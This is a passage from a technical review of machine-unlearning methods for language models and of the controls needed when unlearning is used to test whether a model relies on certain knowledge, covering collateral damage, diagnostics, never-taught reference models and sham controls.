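Gentler unlearning could limit the damage, but the model may then still be able to use the fact. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, argue that current methods can't avoid both problems. They tested six methods on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using news articles, the Harry Potter books and hazardous biology from WMDP. The methods were RMU, task vectors, and four combinations that paired gradient ascent or NPO with one of two retain-set terms.

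They measured how much each word $x_i$ in a prompt $x$ contributes to an answer $y$ by leaving it out:

$$C(x_i, y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x \setminus \{x_i\}),$$

where the log-probabilities are averages over the words of the answer. On news questions, the unlearned models still relied on the original keywords in 70% of the cases where they kept the fact, but only 35% where they seemed to have lost it. The researchers then added a short instruction to focus on the original keywords. Averaged over the six methods, this brought back 51% of the lost answers about news, 31% about Harry Potter and 54% about biology, without any change to the weights.

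The biology figure is probably too high as a measure of remaining knowledge. The questions are multiple choice, and the researchers tried different subsets of the keywords for each one, so a model that only changed its guess with each prompt would often pick the right option. Giving the same instructions to a model that was never taught the material would show how often that happens. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the news and Harry Potter results, because those questions were not multiple choice.

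To study destruction, Zhang, Qian and colleagues trained slightly longer than usual and saved each model at five points. They compared the share of lost answers that came back with the share of answers that were irrelevant or nonsensical. No method brought both shares close to zero. NPO with one of the retain-set terms left knowledge recoverable at first but became destructive as training continued, while RMU rarely caused collapse but left much of the knowledge recoverable.

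They attribute collapse to losses that penalize every word in the forget set, including common ones such as "when" and "get". Their evidence is that no word in the prompt contributes to a collapsed model's answer, but that would be true of any model that ignores its prompt, whatever the cause of the failure. The explanation does fit the *TOFU* result that unlearning raised the loss more for shared templates than for names.

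When unlearning is used to test whether a model relies on certain knowledge, the test misses that reliance if the model can still access the knowledge, and falsely indicates reliance if unlearning destroys other knowledge needed for the answers. Stronger unlearning can therefore replace the first error with the second, while the share of changed answers keeps rising.

The dilemma may not be permanent. In relearning tests by Xiao and colleagues, the best combination of methods made the years of events hard to recover, with little loss on MMLU. But MMLU doesn't test whether the model kept its other knowledge about those events.

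### Separating targeted change from collapse

TRIAGE is a framework for telling these cases apart. Ataee and Triantafillou, who developed it, compare three kinds of text: the forget set, adjacent text from the same field that the model should keep, and generic text. For each kind, they estimate how sensitive the loss $L$ is to every weight $w$ by squaring the gradient for that weight and averaging over the texts $x$:

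$$s_w = \mathbb{E}_x\left[(\partial L(x)/\partial w)^2\right].$$

They then calculate how far unlearning shifted the whole list of sensitivities, as a percentage of its original size. Ideally, the shift is large for the forget set and small for the other two kinds of text.

The table gives results for five of the twelve methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with hazardous biology and cybersecurity as the target. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and DPO stands for direct preference optimization. The accuracy columns show the percentage of the original accuracy that was lost.

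| | Shift, forget set | Shift, adjacent text | Shift, generic text | Accuracy lost, target | Accuracy lost, adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 48 | 28 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.4 | 6.6 | 0.5 | 54 | 49 |
| NPO | 6.1 | 12.2 | 1.9 | 29 | 16 |
| DPO | 7.6 | 17.8 | 0.2 | 9 | 7 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2 | 6.9 | 15.3 | 55 | 57 |

Of the twelve methods, only RMU both clearly affected the weights and shifted the forget set more than adjacent text. Even RMU reduced accuracy on the adjacent subjects by more than half as much as on the target. A test with only forget-set and generic text would have missed the damage to adjacent subjects for every method in the table except gradient ascent, which damaged everything.

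The general damage also explains some apparent resistance to relearning. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 forgotten documents. Accuracy on the target rose by 6 to 30 points in the five models that had changed without collapsing, but by at most 1.2 points in the three collapsed models they tested. Accuracy also hardly rose in three models that unlearning had left almost unchanged, because they had nothing to relearn. A small gain in a relearning test can therefore mean that unlearning removed the knowledge, destroyed the model, or did nothing. Measuring accuracy on generic questions, and on the target before fine-tuning, is enough to identify the last two cases.

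The sensitivity measure is less useful for predicting damage near the target. Across the twelve methods, the gap in sensitivity between target and adjacent text had almost no correlation with the gap in accuracy (−0.13). Of the methods in the table, DPO had the largest shift on adjacent text but the smallest loss of accuracy on it. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that the measure may pick up changes that don't affect behavior, or that the questions may miss some damage. For a probe, which interprets behavior, it seems safer to rely on the questions and use the sensitivities as a warning.

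### One method can do more damage in one model than in another

Interpretability researchers have long suspected that unlearning does more damage to other knowledge when the model's representations of it overlap with those of the target. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested this by keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed and varying only the model.

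The researchers trained six models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment were the adjacent set, and the rest were the retain set. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. Under Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), biology articles update only these reserved weights, and the model processes a tenth of the other articles with those weights switched off. The six models used SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training.

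The researchers measured entanglement by averaging the final-layer activations for each passage into one vector and comparing the biology vectors with the others. Their main measure, the Variance Entanglement Score, is high if the vectors vary widely within each group and the groups' averages are close together. Biology became more separate by this measure with more SGTM, mostly between 40% and 60%, and two standard measures of the distance between distributions gave the same result.

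They then unlearned biology from all six models and compared the damage once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability of each token had fallen by about a third. With weighted gradient ascent and with RMU, the loss on retained text rose about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones. With a third method, which trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values, it rose only 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. The damage was greater on adjacent subjects than on the retain set. The more entangled models also did worse on adjacent subjects with two of the methods, but the results for RMU were unclear.

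This is good evidence that the model itself affects the amount of damage, but it doesn't isolate the effect of entanglement. SGTM also concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, which could make that knowledge easier to remove even if the representations overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models.

The cause of the damage hardly matters when comparing models, because a difference in damage can look like a difference in dependence. Suppose 20% of answers rely on the target in each of two models, and unlearning blocks it completely in both. If damage changes 5% of the other answers in the first model and 20% in the second, then 24% of all answers change in the first and 36% in the second. An experimenter who compared these scores directly would wrongly conclude that the second model relies on the target 50% more than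 the first.

TRIAGE found similar differences between ordinary models. RMU hardly affected Qwen3-32B, shifted the forget set most in two Llama models, and shifted adjacent text at least as much in Zephyr-7B. The settings may explain part of this, since TRIAGE lists one learning rate per method for all the models. FUR uses a separate learning rate for each model, but that may not equalize the damage close to a reasoning step either.

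### Searching for side effects that nobody predicted

Adjacent questions reveal damage only where a researcher thinks to look. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers that the original and altered models gave to similar prompts, and writes a hypothesis about how the answers differ. A second language model scores how well each of a set of new answers fits the hypothesis, without being told which model wrote it. The hypothesis passes if these scores separate the original model from the altered one better than chance, after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

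The researchers applied this to a version of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned Harry Potter. None of 135 hypotheses passed on prompts about personality and values, and on average fewer than one of 15 passed on TruthfulQA. But about 10 of 50 passed on BOLD, a set of sentence openings about people and other entities. The unlearned model more often left blanks, gave people the wrong roles, or made up vague stories in place of facts. Unlearning had trained the model to replace details from the books with generic ones, and this intended response may have spread to other subjects.

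The effect was small. Someone given one answer from each model could use a typical validated hypothesis to pick out the unlearned model's answer about 59% of the time, or 64% with the best hypothesis, compared with 50% by guessing. Still, probes often use this kind of question about people and places. The search also tests typical answers, so it can miss rare failures. It recovered all 36 personalities that the researchers had deliberately given a model, but they used an explicit instruction in the prompt, which changes answers much more than most side effects do.

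The same search found an odd side effect of using ROME to insert ten facts into a Llama model, including one about the capital of Albania. The edited model tended to describe entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the USSR. An experimenter who asked it about an actor's profession could easily mistake this error for evidence that the answer depends on one of the edited facts.

### Changes that come from the answer format

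A changed answer may not reflect any knowledge at all. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du et al., 2026) added "I don't know" as option E to multiple-choice questions about forgotten biology. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO chose it very often, which could look like recognition of ignorance, but they chose E about as often when it contained an irrelevant remark about the weather in California. With the options shuffled, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the weather remark 18%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

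These models had learned to avoid the letters A to D. Since FUR also has models answer with a letter, a weaker version of the same habit could change its results. Asking again with the options reordered would show whether a changed answer follows an option's content or its position.

Changed answers can also be unstable. Gu and colleagues took a model that had unlearned biology with RMU and trained it further to say that it didn't know. It then declined to answer 63% of the questions about forgotten material, but when they followed up, it declined again in only about 41% of those cases. An experimenter who asks only once may record a change that would disappear on follow-up. Repeating questions to the original model too would show how many changes come from ordinary variation in answers.

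### Comparing with equally hard questions near the target

Damage to other knowledge is arguably an ordinary source of error that experimenters can measure and subtract. They can then defend the claim that the tested answers rely on the target knowledge if unlearning changes those answers clearly more often than it changes answers to equally difficult questions on topics close to the target.

For the Eiffel Tower, the experimenter could ask whether it is taller than 200 meters, to check that the model can still use other facts about the tower. They could also ask whether the Colosseum is in an EU country, to check that the model can still connect a landmark with the EU. RMU might well change the answer about height, because it turns activations into noise on any text about the tower. In that case, a changed answer about whether the Eiffel Tower is in the EU would show that the model needs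 some information about the tower, but would not show that it needs the city in particular.

Suppose an experimenter does this for 100 landmarks, and unlearning the cities changes 45 of the 100 EU answers and 12 of 100 answers to nearby questions. The difference is 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21 to 45. By the formula above, about 38% of the EU answers changed through reliance on the city. Even if damage were twice as common among the EU questions as among the nearby ones, the estimate would still be about 28%.

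The comparison depends on the choice of nearby questions. The original model should be about equally confident in both sets of answers, because uncertain answers change more easily. None of the nearby questions should require the unlearned fact, or the experiment will overestimate damage and understate reliance, though this error is at least a cautious one. Choosing questions too far from the target is worse, because it makes damage look like reliance.

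Work by Su and colleagues could help experimenters choose the right distance. They trained simple models to predict, from the texts alone, how much unlearning one set of passages would damage another. For Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, these predictions explained 75 to 82% of the variation in damage for topics left out of the training, and 57 to 71% for one further topic. An experimenter could therefore pick control questions with about the same predicted damage as the test questions before changing any weights. The experimenter could also include controls at several distances and plot how often the answers change at each one. If the test answers change far more often than the control answers at the same distance, damage is an unlikely explanation. If they change about equally often, the experiment provides no evidence of reliance, however many answers changed.

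## Testing the diagnostics on models whose knowledge is known

On *TOFU*, linear probes and a relearning test gave opposite results on how much knowledge RMU had left in the models. It is hard to tell which result to trust, because nobody knows how much the models actually had.

Kaleem builds models whose knowledge is known in advance and runs the diagnostics on them. If a diagnostic gives the same reading for a model that hides a fact and for one that never learned it, that reading can't show that unlearning removed the fact.

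### Three kinds of model with known contents

The facts concern 156 invented people, each born in one of 12 cities, such as Paris, Cairo or Oslo. The forget set covers 48 of them and the retain set 60. No model is trained on facts about the other 48, who serve as controls. Every city name is a single token, so direct questions, probes and the logit lens all test for the same word. Guessing a city at random would be right 8.3% of the time.

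Kaleem used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters, 12 layers) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million parameters, 28 layers), and made three kinds of reference model, called anchors, from each.

- The *present* anchor learned the birth cities in both sets and answers practically all the questions correctly.
- The *absent* anchor is a never-taught reference, which had the same fine-tuning without the forget set. There are three per model, with different random seeds, and they name the right city for 2 to 6% of the forget-set people.
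- The *suppressed* anchors start from the present anchor and unlearn the forget set with NPO, but their lower layers stay frozen. In GPT-2 these are the first 9 or 11 layers, and in Qwen3 the first 21 or 27.

For any input, the frozen layers of a suppressed anchor output the same activations as the corresponding layers of the present anchor. They therefore still encode whatever they encoded about the birth cities, no matter how rarely the model names those cities.

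The suppressed anchors are new. Dorna and colleagues had already scored diagnostics on 30 models trained with a set of facts and 30 trained without it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) found that one measure based only on outputs separated the two groups very well on the same kind of test. However, neither group contains a model that has learned a fact but suppresses it in its outputs, which is the case an experimenter most needs to recognize.

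### A matched operating point and a common score

Because stronger unlearning does more damage, Kaleem compares models only at a matched operating point. This is the earliest saved version that meets three conditions:

- accuracy on the forget set is at most 15%
- accuracy on the retain set is at least 80% of the present anchor's
- perplexity on generic sentences is at most 1.2 times the present anchor's.

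Few ordinary methods qualified, and gradient difference never did. RMU failed on GPT-2, where forget-set accuracy stayed at 99% or more until perplexity was too high, and it barely qualified on Qwen3. NPO qualified in two of three runs on GPT-2. To include all three NPO runs on Qwen3, Kaleem had to raise the perplexity limit to 1.35 after seeing the first results.

Each diagnostic gives a score $s$ for every forget-set person. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) then compares a model $M$ with a never-taught reference:

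$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_M > s_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_M = s_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $s_M$ and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the scores of randomly chosen people under the two models. At 0.5, the diagnostic can't tell the models apart. At 1, every score from $M$ is higher than every score from the reference, and at 0 every score is lower. Comparing one never-taught reference with the other two shows how far AUROC strays from 0.5 by chance. On GPT-2 the range was 0.44 to 0.56. It was similar for most diagnostics on Qwen3, but 0.37 to 0.63 for two of them, including the probability of the correct answer.

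In an earlier version of the analysis, a software error made GPT-2 read prompts at shifted positions when they were padded to equal length. The present anchor's accuracy on the forget set appeared to be 38% instead of 100%, which in an unlearning experiment would look just like forgetting.

### Which diagnostics recognize a hidden fact

Behavior couldn't separate the suppressed anchors from the never-taught references. AUROC was 0.52 to 0.55 on questions worded as in training and 0.51 to 0.58 on reworded questions. An experimenter who only asked the models questions would conclude that the suppressed anchors had lost the facts.

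The internal diagnostics and relearning did separate them, with AUROC between 0.65 and 1.00. The first column below covers the suppressed anchors of both models, and the other columns give the same diagnostics' results for ordinary unlearning. The probe results are for the last layer, except those for NPO on GPT-2, which cover every layer probed.

| | Suppressed anchors | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
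|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, highest middle-layer reading | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

Kaleem concludes that the validated diagnostics give conflicting results for real unlearning methods. The probes indicate that NPO and RMU removed the facts, but the relearning test indicates that they didn't. For RMU, the scores were 0.50 on one test and 0.82 on the other.

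For NPO on Qwen3, the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because probes and relearning gave almost the same AUROC. They disagree on a second scale, which sets the never-taught reference at 0 and the present anchor at 1. On that scale, NPO scores 0.01 to 0.11 with probes and 0.70 to 0.84 with relearning. But the present anchor already answers the forget-set questions, so fine-tuning can hardly improve it, and dividing by its small gain inflates the other models' relearning scores. RMU reaches 3.2, which would mean it holds about three times as much knowledge as the model that knows all the facts. Kaleem acknowledges that the scale is unstable when the two endpoints are close. Relearning also used only one never-taught reference per model, so nobody knows how much its AUROC varies by chance.

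The choice of probed layers explains the RMU result. In Qwen3, RMU changed only the MLPs in the 19th to 21st layers. The first 18 layers are unchanged, so any probe there would give the same reading as in the present anchor, and the RMU model is in effect another suppressed anchor. The reported probes were applied to later layers, after RMU has scrambled the activations. Relearning can use the untouched weights, and the logit lens also found traces of the facts in the middle layers. A low probe reading therefore applies only to the layer it came from, and a test for leftover facts needs to probe the layers before the edit as well.

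The logit lens can fail in a similar way. Lee, Kim and Jo copied activations from an unlearned model into the original model, layer by layer, to see whether the original could still produce the answer from them. In one example, the logit lens indicated that unlearning had erased 80% of a fact, but the copying test indicated 21%. Unlearning had probably changed the form in which the fact was stored, so the fixed last step of the logit lens could no longer decode it, but the original model's remaining layers could. Across the 60 models with and without the facts, AUROC was 0.97 for the copying test, 0.93 for the logit lens and 0.65 for a measure of overall activation similarity.

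### An eraser that a distance rule rejects

Overall distance between activations is an appealing diagnostic because it is easy to compute. In an unpublished earlier version of the study, Kaleem counted a change as specific to the forget set if activations for people in that set moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for control people. To test this rule, Kaleem needed a case in which the information was certainly gone, at least in one sense.

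*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which edits activations so that no linear classifier can use them to predict a concept, such as a person's city, better than it could by always giving the same answer. This happens exactly when the average activation is the same for every city. Equal averages are sufficient because, for the usual convex losses, a linear classifier's average loss on the people from one city is at least its loss on their average activation. If all the averages are equal, the classifier can therefore do no better than one that sees the same input every time, which must always give the same answer.

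With $x$ for an activation and $\mu$ for the overall average, the edit is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW(x - \mu).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions in which the cities' averages differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With 12 cities, there are at most 11 such directions. LEACE moves the activations less than any other edit of this general form that equalizes the averages.

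On GPT-2, LEACE moved the forget-set activations only 1.08 to 1.40 times as far as the control activations, so the rule rejected it at every layer. On Qwen3, LEACE passed only in the upper layers. The rule also accepted a suppressed anchor at Qwen3's last layer, with a ratio of 1.60, although the 27 layers below still held the facts. Kaleem attributes this to distance measuring how far activations moved, not whether their information changed. LEACE also applies the same edit to forget-set and control people. A model that has learned to name birth cities presumably represents some city for control people too, so their activations also move.

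In the known case, the probes' accuracy after LEACE was 0%, while guessing would give 8.3%. This is probably a side effect of fitting LEACE to the same people later used to test the probe. If a city has four people and three of them lie slightly to one side of the common average, the fourth must lie to the other side. A probe trained on those three will then favor other cities for the fourth. Accuracy below chance therefore doesn't mean that more information is gone.

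LEACE also gives no protection against nonlinear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain informative, because LEACE equalizes only the groups' averages, while AUROC depends on rank. If one group scores −1, −1 and 2, and another always scores 0, both average 0, but a random member of the first group ranks below the second group two thirds of the time.

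An eraser can measure how much a model relies on a piece of information without changing the model's weights. *LEACE* removed information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Language models evidently rely heavily on this information. An older eraser also makes linear prediction impossible, but it moves the activations further than necessary. It raised the loss to 3.24 bits. Part of that rise came from damage to other features, so using only this eraser would have led an experimenter to overestimate the reliance.

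### Below the level of a model that never knew

To see how far unlearning overshoots, Kaleem measured the log-probability each model gave the true city, in nats (natural-log units). A drop of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. The never-taught GPT-2 references averaged −9.0 nats, or about 1 in 8,000. This is much lower than an even guess among 12 cities, presumably because these models give one city a high probability and it is usually the wrong one. Every unlearned model gave the true city a far lower probability than the references did.

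Part of this drop is not specific to the forget set. Let $\Delta_F$ be the average change in log-probability relative to the never-taught reference for forget-set people, and $\Delta_C$ the same change for control people. Then

$$\Delta_F = \Delta_C + (\Delta_F - \Delta_C),$$

where the first term is the general part and the second is specific to what the model unlearned. In one NPO run on GPT-2, the total was −23.7 nats. The control people's cities had also dropped by 15.9 nats, although no model had ever learned them. That leaves 7.8 nats specific to the forget set. Unlearning had made a true city about 20 billion times less probable than in the never-taught reference. A factor of about 8 million came from general damage, and a factor of about 2,400 was specific to forgotten people.

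| | General part | Forget-specific part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, NPO | −15.9 | −7.8 | −23.7 |
| GPT-2, suppressed (11 frozen layers) | −14.1 | −22.7 | −36.8 |
| Qwen3, NPO with the largest drop | −14.6 | −31.5 | −46.1 |
| Qwen3, RMU | −1.2 | −6.7 | −7.8 |

Without the control people, two thirds of the drop in the first row would have looked like successful forgetting. Perplexity on generic sentences rose by at most 20%, so it gave little warning. NPO probably taught the model to avoid naming cities in sentences of this kind, whoever they were about.

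Researchers had noticed the overshoot before. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark that includes a retrained model, found that gradient ascent and some versions of NPO made forgotten text so improbable that an attacker could tell it had been in the training data. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) describes the same problem in image classifiers, where a model may only have learned to give a wrong label.

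Kaleem recommends comparing the answer's probability with that of a never-taught reference model, because the test takes little compute and identified every unlearned model in the study. But the test works only because these methods push the probability below the reference level. A method that stopped at that level would pass whether or not it had removed any knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) produced such a case in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by training a small model that had learned English and Korean to copy the outputs of a model that had learned only English. The two models' outputs came to agree almost perfectly, but the first still relearned Korean much faster than the second learned it.

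For an unlearning probe, the overshoot means that an unlearned model may avoid the correct answer, whereas a model that never learned the fact would guess. Suppose an experimenter asks about 100 people born in Paris, "Is the Louvre or the Colosseum closer to this person's birthplace?" The original model gets every question right. A never-taught model would guess, so about 50 answers would change. If the unlearned model has learned to avoid Paris and things connected with it, it might choose the Louvre only 10 times, and 90 answers would change. At least some of those changes would come from information about the birthplace that the model still has, because a model without it couldn't be wrong so consistently. More changes than guessing would produce therefore suggest avoidance, not especially strong reliance on the unlearned fact.

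### When there is no retrained model to compare with

These comparisons need a reference model that was never taught the facts, and one rarely exists for a large model. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) examines how much an experimenter can learn without one. Yang and Yeung taught facts made of invented words to nine models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each. For each of the 45 cases, they trained a matched reference on the same sequence of text without the forget set. They then produced 820 unlearned models.

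They argue that unlearning should restore what the model would have said without the facts, not just make the answers improbable. One way to do this is to train the model to match, on the forget set, the version of itself from before it learned the facts. On wordings used in the training, this method and a task-vector method brought the models about twice as close to the reference as gradient ascent and NPO did, which overshot.

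Agreement with the reference on familiar wordings was a poor guide to whether a model had forgotten the facts. Among models that seemed close to the reference by this measure, the loss on new wordings of the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than for facts the models had never learned, so the right answer was about 17 times as probable as it should have been. These models had forgotten too little, although Kaleem cites the figure as the same phenomenon as over-suppression, which is the opposite. The new wordings may explain much of the difference.

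Yang and Yeung then tried to detect leftover knowledge without the retrained reference. They measured how much a model's loss had changed since before it learned anything, and compared the change on the forgotten facts with the change on similar facts that no model had learned. If the change was significantly lower on the forgotten facts, the test counted this as leftover knowledge. It detected leftover knowledge in the original models in all 45 cases and found none in the retrained reference in 44.

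Even this simple test can fail if it has too few control facts. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ never-learned ones, the smallest p-value the rank test can give is $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. For four of each, that is 1/70, or about 0.014. Testing 20 models at an overall 5% level requires a p-value below 0.0025, so the test could not have rejected the null hypothesis for any of them, however much they remembered. With four forgotten facts and 16 never-learned ones, the smallest p-value is 1/4,845. Adding never-learned facts takes little compute, because the model only has to process them.

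A model can pass the test without matching the reference. Only 28% of the unlearned models that passed were as close to the never-learned level as retrained models would be. For 90% of facts, two retrained models typically differed by less than 0.93 nats, though in one model family the figure was 2.92. The gaps in Kaleem's study are much larger than that.

The method also fails when a model can infer the forgotten facts from what it keeps. On *TOFU*, a model that never learned about the forgotten authors had a loss of 0.5 to 2 on questions about them, because their style gives away much of the answer. On new questions of the same kind, the loss was about 8. No successfully unlearned model could be expected to reach 8, so the test rejected every candidate. Yang and Yeung prove, under some strong assumptions, that nobody can reliably choose a well-unlearned model without the reference unless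 they can work out the right level of forgetting from what they can observe. The Eiffel Tower example would have the same problem.

Comparing a model with a retrained reference doesn't make output tests reliable either. Yang and Yeung took models that knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the score of each answer meant to be forgotten, right before the model chose its next word. In 12 of the 45 cases, these models passed every output test, including the comparison with the reference, because the subtraction happened to bring the answer's score to about the right level. Relearning would have immediately shown that the models still knew the facts.

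### How far the calibration reaches

Kaleem's models have fewer than 600 million parameters, and each forgotten fact is a single word that the model learned in brief fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that such facts can be much easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, so the results may not carry over to what a large model knows about Paris. The suppressed anchors also hide facts in only one way, which leaves the lower layers unchanged. Diagnostics that passed this test might miss a fact that another method had spread over many layers in a form no linear probe can read.

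The study also validates only tests of whether a model has forgotten something. It includes no second behavior that might depend on the birth cities, so it can't show whether a changed answer is good evidence that a behavior relies on the unlearned knowledge. Testing that would require models for which we know both what they learned and which behaviors depend on it. One model could learn only each person's city and have to infer the country, while another also learned the country separately. Unlearning the cities should then change the first model's answers about countries but not the second model's.

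## Checks an unlearning measurement needs

Long before anyone unlearned facts from a language model, researchers studied brains, computer chips and neural networks by removing parts and observing what failed. Many of their mistakes can also be made with unlearning probes, and many of their controls still apply. The table lists seven checks.

| Check | Error it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the quantity to be measured | Treating "never trained on it", "can't use it" and "won't say it" as the same thing | None, if done in advance |
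| Confirm the forgetting with an internal diagnostic and a relearning test | Taking an unchanged answer as independence when the model could still use the fact | Access to the weights and a short fine-tuning run per model |
| Unlearn a matched but irrelevant target (sham unlearning) | Mistaking damage for reliance | At least twice as many unlearning runs |
| Vary the strength | Relying on one arbitrary setting | More testing, but little more training if each run saves several versions |
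| Repeat with other methods and seeds | Mistaking a quirk of one method or run for a property of the model | Multiplies everything above |
| Restore the information and see whether the behavior returns | Mistaking lasting damage for missing information | A changed prompt or a short fine-tuning run |
| Compare with a never-taught reference | Mistaking avoidance for ignorance, or lucky guesses for independence | Modest for facts taught by fine-tuning, usually out of reach for pretrained ones |

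Testing two methods with three seeds each, and a sham for every run, takes 12 runs per question. At about 20 minutes per run, FUR would need four hours per question, or about 38 days of GPU time for 230 questions. A reasonable compromise is to apply all the checks to a random sample of 30 questions, which takes five days, and run the plain test on the rest.

### Settling the question in advance

*Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) shows why researchers need to state the quantity they are measuring. Mazhar and Galhotra trained a model on partly simulated heart-disease data, then retrained it without the information on smoking. Smoking no longer mattered by two standard measures of feature importance. But when they changed whether a patient smoked and let the change carry through to blood pressure and body mass index, the model's prediction still changed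 substantially.

They count this as leftover influence through proxy pathways, which is correct for a regulator who wants smoking to have no effect on the prediction. But the retrained model never receives the smoking record, so it can't be relying on it. The Eiffel Tower example has the same ambiguity. If the model forgets the city and infers "EU" from French words in the question, the answer no longer needs the stored city, although it still depends on where the tower is.

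Averages can also hide a model's reliance on a piece of information. In data on drug use, education seemed to matter little because it lowered the predicted risk through one set of traits and raised it through another. In data on income, age had a moderate effect overall but a dominant one among people under 40. Researchers using an unlearning probe should therefore count the answers that changed in each direction and report the counts for each kind of question, since the average change in probability can be zero even when many answers change.

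The experimenter should also confirm that the model has forgotten the target knowledge before looking at the behavior of interest. In Yang's proposed test of rediscovery, a success counts only if the model has first passed checks for leftover knowledge. One internal diagnostic isn't enough, because in Kaleem's tests probes and relearning could give conflicting results for the same model.

Even two diagnostics don't show that the model can no longer use the unlearned fact to produce the behavior. A positive control can help, using questions that need the fact but don't ask for it directly. "Is the Eiffel Tower in the same city as the Louvre?" comes close. If the model still answers many such questions correctly, unchanged answers about the EU are uninformative.

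### From random directions to sham unlearning

In animal studies, a sham operation repeats the surgery without removing the target. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used a similar control in an early deletion experiment on language models. They asked whether BERT, which predicts words from their context, relies on grammatical information such as parts of speech.

Their method leaves the weights alone and edits the activations $H$. It trains a linear classifier $W_i$ to predict the property, removes the directions that the classifier uses, and repeats this with a new classifier until none does better than always giving the most common label. Each removal is a projection $P_i$ with

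$$W_i P_i H = 0.$$

One control removes the same number of random directions. A selectivity control gives the removed property back as an explicit label and fine-tunes the last step of the model to use it. If word prediction recovers, losing the property can account for the damage. The table gives the percentage of words the model predicted correctly when it could see the word itself. The original accuracy was 94%.

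| Property | Directions removed | Random removal | Targeted removal | Targeted removal, property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |

The result for coarse parts of speech is convincing, because removing that information lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that information about grammatical relations is important, but this is much less clear. They removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, which lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82. When they hid the word from the model, as in BERT's training, random and targeted removal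 both left an accuracy of 4.7%, so that version of the test provides no evidence that BERT relies on the information.

The start of a phrase shows the opposite pattern. A linear probe could tell whether a word started a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common label, yet removing this information did not make word prediction worse. The last layer evidently contained the information even though predicting the word did not require it.

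The selectivity control also needs to be run on an undamaged model, because the label and the fine-tuning raise even that model's accuracy by 3 to 4 points. This is why accuracy for coarse parts of speech rose above the original 94%. Full recovery therefore means about 97 or 98%. Coarse parts of speech roughly reached that level, but fine ones did not.

### Why random damage is too weak a control

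A control that removes random directions can't detect the problem Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) identified in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Suppose a model predicts people's professions, and gender and profession are correlated in the data. A classifier trained to detect gender will tend to also use some information about profession. Kumar and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that this can happen even if gender features alone would give perfect accuracy, because adding profession separates the hardest examples by a wider margin. Removing the direction the classifier learned then also removes some of the model's information about profession.

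To test this, they trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers couldn't learn to use it. Removing the concept should not have hurt their accuracy. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Removal eventually reduced its accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. Amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that the classifier relied on negation.

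Stopping removal earlier didn't always help. On artificial text with a strong correlation, removal had already made one classifier more sensitive to the concept by the time its accuracy began to drop. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing every removal method on a model known not to use the concept. For an unlearning probe, that could be the model proposed earlier that learns each person's country separately from the city.

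A good sham must be as closely related to the task as the real target is, because a concept correlated with the task often overlaps with what the task requires, while a random direction rarely does. The sham results for FUR by Mitsuhashi and colleagues show how much this matters.

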